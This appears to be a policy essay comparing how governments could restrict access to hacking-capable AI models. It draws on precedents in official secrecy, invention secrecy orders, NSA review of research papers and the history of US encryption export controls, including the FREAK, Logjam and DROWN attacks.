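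The UK government has other powers that might matter in an emergency. Its export rules let officials tell a company that it needs a licence to export an unlisted item that may be for military use in certain countries, including China. This power is the nearest British equivalent to an is-informed letter, but it covers only particular military uses and exports from the UK, so it could not stop an American company from serving British customers from American servers. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to supply a program believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking offences. The Act punishes suppliers for what they knew or intended, and does not have officials manage a list of approved users.

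### Rules on paper and in use

Comparing legal texts shows what officials may do and what a company can demand in return. It shows much less about how officials behave, as the gap between the voluntary American framework and Kessler's remarks to the House suggests.

China's industry ministry expects more from researchers than the 2021 provisions appear to require. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used in a huge number of programs, and privately told the American foundation that maintains it. The provisions appear to allow this, and they place the two-day reporting duty on a product's provider. Alibaba was not Log4j's provider, but the ministry still suspended a partnership with its cloud division for six months because the company had not told the ministry promptly.

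Rights of appeal can also protect companies less in practice than the law suggests. China's regulations on technology trade let companies ask for an official review of an export decision or go to court, but a developer that depends on the ministry for its next licence may not want to sue it. American companies may be reluctant to sue the Commerce Department for the same reason. The EU's procedure looks the most protective of the four, but the Commission's enforcement power is only four months old, so there is little practice to judge it by.

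| State | Thing controlled | Who decides | Are the criteria public? | Is there an appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Foreign use of named models, under the June letters; early access to covered frontier models | Commerce for the letters; the NSA for the threshold; developers and officials for partners | No. The threshold is classified and the framework unpublished | The letters and the order provide none; a court challenge is possible but difficult |
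| China: public services | AI services offered to the public in China | Cyberspace Administration | Mostly, in the measures and the technical standard | No special procedure; general administrative law applies |
| China: software flaws | Reporting and sharing of newly found flaws | Industry ministry, with the police and the internet regulator | Yes, though officials have expected more than the text requires | Against penalties, under general law |
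| China: exports | Transfer of listed AI technology abroad; registration now, licences or bans if the draft becomes final | Commerce ministry, with the science ministry | Yes for the draft list; less so for individual licence decisions | Official review or a court case |
| European Union | Availability of a general-purpose model on the EU market | European Commission | Yes, but with broad terms such as "serious and substantiated concern" | Normally a hearing first, then the EU courts |
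| United Kingdom | Nothing; the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement | The developer | The institute publishes some methods and results, but there is no pass mark | Nothing to appeal against |

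## What official secrecy can and cannot cover

The United States has older ways than export law to keep dangerous knowledge from the public. Officials can classify a document, order an inventor to keep an invention secret, or ask scientists to withhold a paper. These measures stop people from learning something, but thousands of customers can use an AI model on its developer's servers without learning how it works. A law that kept the design of Fable 5 secret would therefore not necessarily have stopped anyone from using it.

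### Classification depends on ownership

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the general rules for classifying information. Under the text on the White House's *21st Century Government* page, officials must meet four conditions to classify information. Someone with the authority to classify must make the decision. The information must belong to a category listed in the order. The official must expect its disclosure to damage national security and be able to identify or describe the damage. The government must own or control the information, have produced it, or have had it produced.

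The order's categories are broad enough to cover a model with hacking abilities. They include cryptology, scientific and technological matters, and the vulnerabilities of systems that bear on national security. But ownership is an obstacle to classifying Fable 5, because Anthropic trained the model itself and keeps the weights. Commerce might argue that it controlled the model in June, when Lutnick decided by letter who could use it. But the order defines control as the power of the agency that *originates* information to regulate access to it, and Commerce did not originate Fable 5. President Carter's 1978 order was more explicit. It barred officials from classifying independent private research until the government acquired a proprietary interest in it, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

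The government can still classify material related to a commercial model, such as its own test results, flaws its staff find by using the model, and a special version that a company builds for it under contract. A contractor who produces something that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. These powers do not let officials classify a product that a company developed independently and already sells, though they could first try to buy the rights from a willing developer.

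### Nuclear weapons information is secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 has no such ownership condition. It restricts information about designing nuclear weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified the information. In 1978, the Justice Department described the Act as automatically classifying such information when government or private researchers create it. People call this information "born classified".

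Officials were less sure of this power than the phrase suggests. In 1960 several American companies began exploring gas centrifuges, which can produce uranium for bombs. The Atomic Energy Commission later drafted a rule for restricted data that private companies generated without government help. In 1965 a Justice Department lawyer told the commission that his department was "not completely satisfied" that the Act covered private data or authorised the rule. A committee of New York lawyers pointed out that the Act did not mention people who had no access to government information. The department eventually accepted a revised draft, but the commission never issued the rule and went back to "no-fund contracts", in which a company agreed to secrecy without receiving government money. Anthropic's commitments of June 2026 are similar in that the government obtained by agreement what it might have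 struggled to defend as a regulation.

The best-known court test of the Act began in February 1979, when a freelance writer, Howard Morland, finished an article for *The Progressive* magazine on how a hydrogen bomb works. He had researched it independently. The magazine sent a copy to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy, and the department replied that parts of it were restricted data. The department offered to let the article run if the magazine cut or rewrote those parts, but the editors refused.

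The federal judge in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* heard from both sides before he temporarily barred publication on 9 March, and he issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March (Warren, 1979). Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because a country also needs heavy industry and skilled scientists to build a hydrogen bomb. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country "to move faster" by steering it away from some unproductive approaches. He compared this to publishing troop movements in wartime, which the Supreme Court had suggested in 1931 a government could prevent. His reasoning is close to the head-start argument for restricting AI models, because he wanted to avoid helping other countries build the bomb sooner.

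The delay lasted about six months. On 27 August a computer programmer in California, Charles Hansen, sent a letter with substantially the same information to three members of Congress and several newspapers. The government got an order against a student newspaper in Berkeley on 15 September, but a different paper, in Wisconsin, printed the letter the next day. On 17 September the Justice Department dropped the case as moot because the basic secrets were now public. An appeals court had heard arguments four days earlier but never ruled on the injunction.

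The Department of Energy later counted the case as a success for the Act, since two judges had enforced it, and as a failure to keep the information secret. Both judgements are fair, because the government could stop the publishers it knew about but not an independent source that it discovered too late. A court order stopping one developer from publishing a model's weights would have the same weakness if another developer could publish an equally capable model. It would also have less legal support. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, when the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War, Justice White stressed that Congress had not authorised the government to stop them. In 1979 the government could point to the Atomic Energy Act, but it has no comparable statute for AI models.

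Congress could pass a law making exploits secret from the moment they are created, but automatic secrecy is a poor fit for knowledge of software flaws. Few private citizens need to know how a hydrogen bomb works to do their jobs, whereas anyone who maintains a program may need to know how an exploit works. Unless the law had very broad exceptions, it would make an ordinary bug report an offence.

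### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also covers private work, but only when someone applies for a patent. Patent examiners check each application against defence agencies' lists of sensitive subjects and show the agencies any matches. If the head of an agency believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the patent office must impose a secrecy order. The order lasts a year, but the agency can have it renewed indefinitely. An inventor who deliberately breaks it risks up to two years in prison. Inventors who obey can claim compensation.

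The House Committee on Government Operations found that the patent office received 107,409 applications in the 1979 fiscal year, showed 4,829 to the agencies and issued 243 secrecy orders. Of the inventions covered, 200 had applications that were already marked as classified when they arrived, mostly from the government and its contractors. The agencies were therefore mainly using the Act to protect information that was already classified.

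The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* reports similar patent office figures for recent years. The federation, a research group that has long campaigned against excessive secrecy, also counts "John Doe" orders, which apply to private inventors whose work the government has no stake in.

| Fiscal year | New orders | John Doe orders | Orders in force at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
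| 2020 | 45 | 21 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 29 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 1 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 25 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 0 | 6,471 |

Over the five years, private inventors received 76 of the 674 new orders, or about 11%. The sharp rise in 2024 came mostly from the Navy and Air Force and involved no private inventors. According to the patent-law video *Your patent sucks*, 6,543 orders were in force by fiscal 2025, and private inventors had received another 18 orders. The figures do not show what the inventions were. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) noted that the agencies have not released their current criteria.

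Two secrecy orders on private inventions became public in 1978. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, had invented a device for protecting computers with encryption. On 21 April he received a secrecy order that the NSA had requested. It contained no explanation of the danger, no duration and no information about how to appeal. It required him to list everyone who had seen the work, which was difficult because his department might have sent his technical report to anyone who asked. At about the same time, Carl Nicolai and two colleagues received an order on a cheap voice scrambler for radios and telephones. Both orders led to protests and newspaper stories. The patent office withdrew Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October.

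The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, later told Congress that the law was sound but that the government had applied it carelessly. He described Davida's case as one in which "a middle level employee could say no". His own staff had been split over the scrambler. These cases show that the agency could silence a private inventor by mistake and that publicity could help to reverse the mistake. They are little evidence of how often it made mistakes, because nobody can check the cases of inventors who obeyed quietly. By 1980 no court had reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate, and the Federation of American Scientists (2013) knew of no challenge by a private inventor on free-speech grounds.

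An AI developer could easily avoid the Act by keeping its methods as trade secrets and never applying for a patent. Inman said there would have been no question of a secrecy order if Davida had simply published in academic journals. If a developer did apply for a patent, say on a new way of training models to find flaws, an order could stop it from describing the method to other companies. The order probably would not stop it from selling access to the finished model, since customers who send prompts do not learn the method.

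### Sending papers to the NSA

Officials also tried to influence cryptography research before it reached a journal or the patent office. In August 1980 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main government funder of basic research, told the computer scientist Leonard Adleman that it would not fund parts of his project. The NSA had reviewed his proposal and wanted to fund the work itself. Adleman refused because he feared the agency would classify his results. The NSF approved his grant in December, but required him to report any results that might need classification and to wait up to 60 days for a decision before publishing them. These conditions gave officials influence that the classification rules did not, but only over researchers who needed the grant.

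In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, formed the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts that the group considered but rejected compulsory review. The members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary scheme.

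In 1981 the group proposed a trial in which the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA would return each one promptly and explain, as far as it could, any cuts or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could ask a five-member committee to review the paper. The NSA's director would appoint two members and the president's science adviser three, so the agency would not have a majority. Authors and journals could ignore the result.

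Researchers had sent the NSA about 46 papers by the time Wallerstein wrote in 1982. The agency objected to two and settled both cases with the authors. The field had only a few dozen researchers and produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so a good share of the field seems to have participated. However, Wallerstein doesn't say how many authors declined, and those with the most sensitive results had the most reason to decline.

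Davida was the only member of the group to vote against the plan. He argued that no one could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge about real systems, and that a voluntary scheme could be a first step towards a compulsory one. The NSA was also dissatisfied, because it worried that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough might slip through while the journal and the agency were reading it at the same time.

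It is unclear when the scheme ended, but a case from 1989 shows how it could fail. Xerox voluntarily sent the NSA a paper in which its researcher Ralph Merkle described new encryption methods. The agency asked Xerox, a large government contractor, not to publish it, and the company agreed. But the agreement did not bind others who held copies, and one of the paper's reviewers gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who posted it on the internet. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) later listed NSA review of material for open meetings among the causes of conflict between academic and government cryptographers.

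Of these precedents, the 1981 scheme comes closest to the framework under the June 2026 order, which lets developers show the government a model before releasing it. Both depend on a small group of participants and on the NSA's technical skill. Wallerstein thought these conditions made cryptography a special case, and they hold fairly well for frontier AI, which only a few companies can build. He also noted that the NSA rarely found a paper that raised concerns, whereas the most capable new models are now likely to raise them routinely.

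Developers also have more to lose by cooperating than professors did. A professor whose paper appeared two months late lost little, but a developer may lose a large share of its revenue if its main product is two months late. Researchers in 1981 were free to ignore the NSA's advice, whereas developers in 2026 who are thinking of refusing have Kessler's warning to the House to consider. A developer that disagrees with the NSA also has no publicly known equivalent of the committee of five.

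### Fundamental research and the flu papers

In September 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189, which tried to settle how the government should treat university science. It covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. If national security requires control over the results of federally funded fundamental research, the government should classify them. Otherwise it should leave them unrestricted, unless a statute restricts them. The directive was meant to prevent informal restrictions that fall between classification and open publication.

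The directive gives little protection to a commercial model. The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development, whose results companies ordinarily keep private. A university team that publishes a federally funded study of how well AI models write exploits would have a good claim to protection, but Anthropic would not for Fable 5. The directive is still a useful comparison, because early access for trusted partners is the kind of middle course it was meant to avoid.

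A dispute over influenza research in 2011 and 2012 showed how hard that middle course can be. Two teams with US government funding, one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu viruses so that they spread through the air between ferrets. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government would arrange for scientists and health officials who needed those details to receive them.

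The board could only advise, and the government had not classified the research. The journals held the papers while officials tried to work out who should see the full versions. This was hard because many of the people watching for dangerous mutations worked in countries with H5N1 outbreaks and were far from the recipients the American government usually trusted. Officials did not produce a working system in time. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published the first in May and *Science* the second in June. The Dutch government had made Fouchier get an export licence before he sent his revised paper abroad.

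Selective access is much easier with a hosted AI model than with a paper, because a company can close a user's account, while nobody can take back a paper's withheld pages once they are shared. The other problem from 2012 remains, which is deciding who genuinely needs access and including those who are abroad. Lutnick's list of 26 June 2026 left out Glasswing's foreign partners.

### Should the threshold be secret?

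Classification is well suited to one part of the 2026 arrangement, the tests that decide whether a model is a covered frontier model. The government produces these tests itself under the White House order of June, so it can lawfully classify them even though it cannot classify the models.

There are good reasons to keep the individual test problems secret, beyond the risk that a developer trains its model to fail them. A model that has seen the problems in training may score well without being able to solve new ones. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, adds that secrecy prevents adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. If the tests use unpatched flaws that the NSA knows about, publishing the tests would reveal those flaws to attackers.

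These reasons are weaker for the threshold, the level of ability at which a model becomes covered. The main worry about publishing the threshold is that developers would aim just below it, but a large developer can roughly locate it even if it is secret. Suppose a developer scores its models from 0 to 100 on its own hacking tests. If the NSA says that a model scoring 50 is not covered and one scoring 70 is, the developer knows that the threshold falls somewhere between them, as long as its tests measure about the same thing as the NSA's. A ruling on a third model, scoring 60, would halve the range. Any company that submits models regularly can do this. A new competitor with no previous results cannot, so secrecy works best against the companies whose attempts to stay just below the threshold are the least concern.

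Secrecy also makes planning harder. A developer that could estimate the result in advance would know whether to plan for the government's early access, how strong to make its safeguards and whether to ask for a decision at all. Without a public definition, developers have to guess or ask early, and small ones may not know whom to ask. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right have called for the framework's publication. The White House had previewed it for selected technology companies and had reportedly left out most smaller and open-source developers. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information *in order to* restrain competition, but an accidental advantage for large companies would not break that rule.

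Errors are a more serious problem. A test can understate a model's ability if the testers use poor tools or stop too early, and it can overstate the danger if the problems resemble ones the model has already seen. Outside researchers usually catch such mistakes by repeating the test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that here the NSA both sets the standard and applies it. The order lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", which does not guarantee that a developer will see enough to find a mistake. Hickok suspects that staff without security clearances may not learn how their own models did. Under Executive Order 13526, only people authorised to hold the information can challenge a classification they think is improper, and they can use that process to contest a test's secrecy but not its result.

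The review itself creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that gathering sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems could make those systems a target. Classification should reduce that risk, but it gives developers no way to judge how well the government protects the information they hand over.

Officials could describe the threshold in words, for example as the ability to take over a defended company network without human help, and keep the test problems and exact scores secret. This would tell attackers little, since Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have already published detailed accounts of what Mythos Preview can do. Executive Order 13526 directs officials to put classified information in a separate addendum, where practicable, if it makes up only a small part of a document.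 The June order requires a classified benchmarking process but does not require the framework around it to be secret.

The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. They have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. But they work under contract for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. A review committee like the one from 1981, with security-cleared members, most of them chosen by someone other than the NSA, could hear a developer's objection without making any test problems public.

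## What export controls on cryptography achieved

Official secrecy gave the NSA little control over companies that sold encryption, and the voluntary paper review of 1981 covered only researchers who agreed to take part. The United States relied on export controls to restrict products. It listed encryption as a munition, alongside tanks and missiles, until late 1996, and kept strict limits on exports until January 2000. The controls lasted long enough for people to measure some of their effects, which nobody can yet do for the order of June 2026.

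Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In a study published by the National Academies in 1996, a committee led by Kenneth Dam, a former deputy secretary of state, identified two purposes behind the export controls. The government wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption so that its intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign messages. It also wanted to know what American companies were building and to influence it, which it could do because exporters had to submit their products for approval. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would lose access to more and more messages in the long run, but they wanted to delay that loss.

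### From munition to ordinary software

Until 1983 every export of encryption needed its own licence from the State Department, which runs the munitions list. The department then relaxed the rules in steps. By 1990 products that only check a user's identity or detect tampering had moved to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods, because they don't keep data secret. In 1992, after an agreement with the Software Publishers Association, mass-market programs could move there too if their secret keys were at most 40 bits long. The committee looked for the analysis behind the 40-bit limit but found none, and thought the limit was most likely a political compromise.

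Exporters much preferred Commerce to the State Department. State could take as long as it liked, refuse a licence on very general grounds and ignore foreign availability (the extent to which buyers could get a good substitute from another country). No court could review its decision. Commerce had to decide within 120 days, give specific grounds for a refusal and take foreign availability into account.

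Companies could still apply to export stronger products case by case. The State Department usually approved sales to banks and to the foreign offices of American-controlled firms, so these organisations were in effect trusted partners. But the policy was not in the regulations, and a seller often could not find out in advance whether a foreign customer counted as American-controlled. The committee heard about a multinational company with customer support offices in China, where intruders apparently copied its paper documents and computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but the site belonged to a Chinese company and so did not easily qualify for strong encryption.

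The State Department and the NSA also claimed control over programs that contained no encryption but were designed to let users add it. The regulations did not mention such programs. Companies disliked the claim but generally did not challenge it.

### What 40 bits meant

A key of *n* bits is a string of *n* digits, each 0 or 1, so there are 2^*n* possible keys. If the encryption method has no other weakness, an attacker has to try keys until one works, which on average takes about half of them. In January 1996 a student at MIT broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days, using a single $83,000 graphics computer that tested about 830,000 keys a second. The table applies that speed to longer keys.

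| Key length | Possible keys | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2,750 years |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 700,000 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.3 × 10^25 years |

Each extra bit doubles the work of guessing a key, so a 128-bit key is 2^88 (about 3 × 10^26) times as hard to guess as a 40-bit key. A billion machines, each a million times faster than the student's, would need about 13 billion years, roughly the age of the universe, to try every 128-bit key. Keys of 56 bits were broken much sooner than the table suggests, because an attacker can divide the search among many chips. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

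The NSA could presumably read messages with 40-bit encryption easily, and many outsiders assumed that this was why it allowed such encryption to be exported. But other people could read the messages too. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, decrypted an order to Netscape's online shop and recovered the fictitious customer's name and address. This took eight days on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. He noted that many people had access to that much computing power, and concluded that the exportable version of Netscape's encryption could not keep out amateurs.

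### Key escrow, and why the policy changed

The Clinton administration tried to solve this with key escrow, in which users get strong encryption but someone else holds a means of unlocking it for the authorities. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed for telephones. The chip encrypted each call with an 80-bit key and sent a block of data from which officials could recover that key. To do so they needed a secret split between two government agencies, which would combine their halves for a lawful wiretap.

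In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the chip checked this block with a code of only 16 bits. With just 65,536 possible codes, a user could try made-up blocks until the chip accepted one, then hold a conversation that officials could not unlock. Few people bought Clipper phones in any case, and foreign customers had reason to avoid a product whose keys the American government held.

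The administration then used export licences to promote the same idea. In 1995 it proposed easing export controls on software with keys of up to 64 bits if the keys were held in escrow. In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department. Its new rules allowed keys of any length in products that gave the authorities a way to recover the keys. For two years, companies could also export 56-bit products without key recovery if they promised to develop it.

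The Commerce Department abandoned most of these controls on 14 January 2000. The *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) of the Bureau of Export Administration, which later became BIS, describes the rules that replaced them. They required a review of each product before sale, reports after export, and licences for sales to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern. Most private customers abroad could now buy encryption of any strength.

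Several pressures had built up by then, and it is hard to say which mattered most. Inexpensive machines had cracked encryption at both the 40-bit and 56-bit limits. Shopping and banking were moving online, where weak encryption put money at risk. The government had lost a court case in California. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records that committees in both houses of Congress advanced encryption bills in 1999, though neither became law. Software companies kept telling officials that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and had begun to collect figures to support the claim.

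### Did the controls slow encryption down?

The National Academies' committee thought that export controls had a "nontrivial" effect on the spread of encryption. American companies accounted for over half of the world's sales of information technology, and the rules clearly kept them from selling much encryption abroad. Few foreign companies filled the gap, because few built encryption into ordinary programs. Hundreds of thousands of people probably had the skill to download a separate encryption program from the internet, but most people never bothered because separate programs are a nuisance.

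The committee was more doubtful about an argument that supporters of the controls often made, that the controls were working because much of the foreign traffic that agencies intercepted was still unencrypted. Americans rarely used encryption either, though no law stopped them, so indifference may explain most of what the controls seemed to achieve. The comparison is imperfect because the export rules also weakened the encryption that Americans could conveniently buy. The committee concluded that both indifference and the controls played a part.

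The slow spread of encryption after 2000 also suggests that the law was only one obstacle. The Commerce Department had removed most of the limits, yet it took until about January 2017 for half of the web pages that Firefox users loaded to be encrypted. Cost, inconvenience and lack of interest were enough to delay adoption for many years.

Controls on American products could do little about the most important targets, because major powers wrote their own encryption, some of it unbreakable in practice. American companies could also help foreigners build encryption that the companies themselves could not freely export. RSA Data Security, which had developed the two encryption methods approved for 40-bit exports, announced that it would fund work by Chinese government scientists on new encryption software. The committee thought this software might be stronger than the American products that qualified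 for easy export.

The main evidence on foreign competition is a list that the security firm Trusted Information Systems began in 1993. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues updated it at George Washington University in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999). They posted requests for information to newsgroups and mailing lists, and searched trade magazines, buyers' guides and the web. They counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 from 29 countries in December 1997. Britain made 139 of them and Germany 104. At least 167, about a fifth, used methods stronger than the 56-bit American standard.

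The study is good evidence that foreigners could get strong encryption without buying American products, but weaker evidence that the controls *caused* foreign companies to make it. The internet was growing quickly, so the number of products would probably have risen under any rules, and some of the increase may reflect a better search for them. Hoffman and colleagues suggested combining their counts with economic data to explain the growth. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work.

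A count of products also doesn't measure sales, and it is weak evidence of quality. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign products to be as good as American ones on average. The National Academies' committee had earlier read brochures and manuals for some of the foreign products on the list and found elementary mistakes. One British product accepted a single-character key, and another manual suggested that a user called Bill might choose "billbum". At that point Trusted Information Systems had obtained copies of fewer than a tenth of the more than 800 products in its worldwide survey. The committee had no reason to think that comparable American products were better.

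The history of Brokat, a German firm that scarcely existed in 1994, shows cause and effect more clearly. Brokat got into internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, according to a 1998 report by advisers to the Commerce Department that Hoffman and colleagues quote. By 1998 it had 250 employees and half of the European market for internet banking software, and encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue. The controls had given it an opening in a business much larger than encryption. Because this is a single case, picked by people who wanted looser rules, it does not show how common such openings were.

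George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* says that the 1999 count "arguably" led to changes in the controls. The government announced its new policy three months after the count appeared, but the announcement also followed years of lobbying, so the timing is weak evidence that the count led to the change.

Defenders of the controls can still argue that they served their purpose, which was to delay the spread of strong encryption. From 1992 to 2000, much of the mass-market software that foreigners used came with no encryption or with encryption that the NSA could probably break. Even people with secrets to keep often use whatever is already on their computer. If the controls kept strong encryption out of the default settings of popular programs for several years, intelligence agencies may have read a great deal that they would otherwise have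 missed. The agencies do not publish what they learned this way, so outsiders cannot weigh it against the lost sales and stolen data.

### How weak exports reached Americans

The United States did not restrict the encryption that Americans could buy or use at home, but many of them got the weaker export version anyway. Netscape offered its browser as a free download and boxed in shops. Foreigners could get the download, so Netscape limited its encryption to the exportable level, while the boxed version had much stronger encryption. Most Americans chose the download because it was more convenient. Microsoft planned to ship Windows NT 4.0 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module that domestic users could replace, but the National Academies' committee expected that many of them never would.

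Writing a second version of a program was fairly cheap, but marketing, supporting and maintaining two versions cost much more, so a company needed unusually strong demand at home to justify a second version. Some companies removed even features that the rules allowed. One told the committee that it had taken out all of a product's cryptography, including the functions for checking users' identities, because it expected trouble over exports. American firms with offices or customers abroad were also at risk, because the export rules helped make the overseas parts of their networks the weakest, and thieves attack a network at its weakest point.

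These effects continued after 2000 because the weak encryption did not disappear with the rules. Engineers had built it into the protocols that browsers and websites use to set up a secure connection. When a browser connects, it sends a list of the encryption methods it supports and the server picks one. In the 1990s the protocols included "export-grade" methods so that an American server could communicate with a foreign browser. Many servers still accepted these methods fifteen years later, although modern browsers no longer listed them. In 2015 and 2016 researchers published three attacks that exploited them.

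| Attack | Published | Export-grade weakness | Vulnerable share of secure sites among the million most popular domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | March 2015 | 512-bit RSA keys | 9.6% |
| Logjam | May 2015 | 512-bit Diffie–Hellman | 8.4% |
| DROWN | March 2016 | 40-bit secret keys | 25% |

RSA and Diffie–Hellman are two ways for computers to agree on a secret key over an open line. Both rely on large numbers, which the 1992 export rules capped at 512 bits. Attackers can use mathematical shortcuts on these numbers instead of guessing blindly, so a 512-bit number protects far less well than a 128-bit secret key.

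In FREAK, an attacker sits between a visitor and a website, for example on a shared wireless network. When the visitor's browser asks for strong RSA, the attacker changes the request to export-grade RSA, and a server that still supports it sends back a 512-bit key. The browser should reject a key it didn't ask for, but many browsers had a bug that made them accept it, as the CERT Coordination Center's *SSL/TLS implementations accept export-grade RSA keys (FREAK attack)* (2015) explains. The attacker could work out the matching private key in several hours on ordinary hardware. Servers typically kept the same weak key until someone restarted them, so the attacker could keep using the private key to read or alter visitors' traffic.

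Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) tested every secure web server they could find at a public internet address. On 3 March, 36.7% of the servers with certificates that browsers trust accepted export-grade RSA. About a week later, 6.5% did. The speed of the fall suggests that hardly anyone needed the old mode and that most operators had never turned it off. Among the most popular sites, the share fell only from 9.6% to 8.5%, and the sites still at risk on 10 March included those of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission. FREAK had also affected the NSA's website.

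*Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, showed that Logjam exploited a flaw in the protocol itself, not a browser bug. The signed part of the server's reply did not state which method the server had chosen, so an attacker could ask the server for export-grade Diffie–Hellman and pass the answer to the browser as if it were the normal kind. Breaking the export-grade encryption took a week of preparation for each 512-bit prime number, and then about a minute per connection. Over 92% of the vulnerable popular sites used one of two primes, so two weeks' preparation was enough to attack all of those sites. Programmers had added the more common prime to Apache, a widely used web server program, in 2005, five years after the government stopped requiring export-grade encryption.

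The DROWN attack worked against visitors with up-to-date browsers. Many servers still supported SSLv2, an obsolete protocol from the 1990s, and used the same long-term key for it as for modern connections. An attacker could record a visitor's modern connections, then send the server thousands of altered messages over SSLv2. The server's replies used 40-bit export-grade keys, and by trying all 2^40 of them the attacker could learn enough to decrypt about one in a thousand of the recorded connections. *DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) reports that the attack took under eight hours on rented computers and cost $440. A third of secure web servers were vulnerable.

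A visitor in Ohio to a website in Texas was exposed to all three attacks, though neither party had ever exported anything. The scans measured this exposure reliably because the researchers tested servers directly instead of relying on operators' reports, but they did not count victims. The DROWN researchers had no reason to believe that anyone had used their attack before they published it. A browser bug, a badly designed protocol and years of neglect by server operators also contributed to the exposure, but without the export rules there would have been no export-grade methods to exploit.

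### What the courts decided about code

Three people who wanted to publish encryption programs sued the government. *Code as Speech* compares their cases and notes in its abstract the oddity central to them, that a person can copyright source code like a book and also patent it like a machine.

In 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which prints the source code of several encryption programs. The department allowed him to export the book but ruled that a floppy disk with the same code was a munition. In 1996 a federal judge in Washington assumed that the First Amendment covered the code but still upheld the restriction, because the government was concerned with what the code did, not the ideas in it. The appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after control of encryption exports had moved to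 the Commerce Department, without ruling on the First Amendment question.

Daniel Bernstein's legal challenge got further. As a doctoral student at Berkeley he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it and, at first, even his academic paper about it. In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three appeal judges held that source code is expression when cryptographers use it to set out their ideas, much as economists use graphs. The licence requirement was therefore a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. The judges found it unconstitutional because officials had unlimited discretion, an application could wait indefinitely once it had gone to the president, and no court could review a refusal.

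The two judges in the majority called their ruling narrow. They did not say that all software is speech, and they expressed no view on object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The third judge dissented, arguing that most people want encryption code for what it does, and that exporting it is closer to supplying a tool than to speaking.

The ruling stood for less than five months. The court withdrew it in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict. A judge dismissed his case for lack of standing in 2003, eight years after he filed it. McCullagh (2003) reported that she did so only after the government said it would no longer try to enforce parts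 of the regulations.

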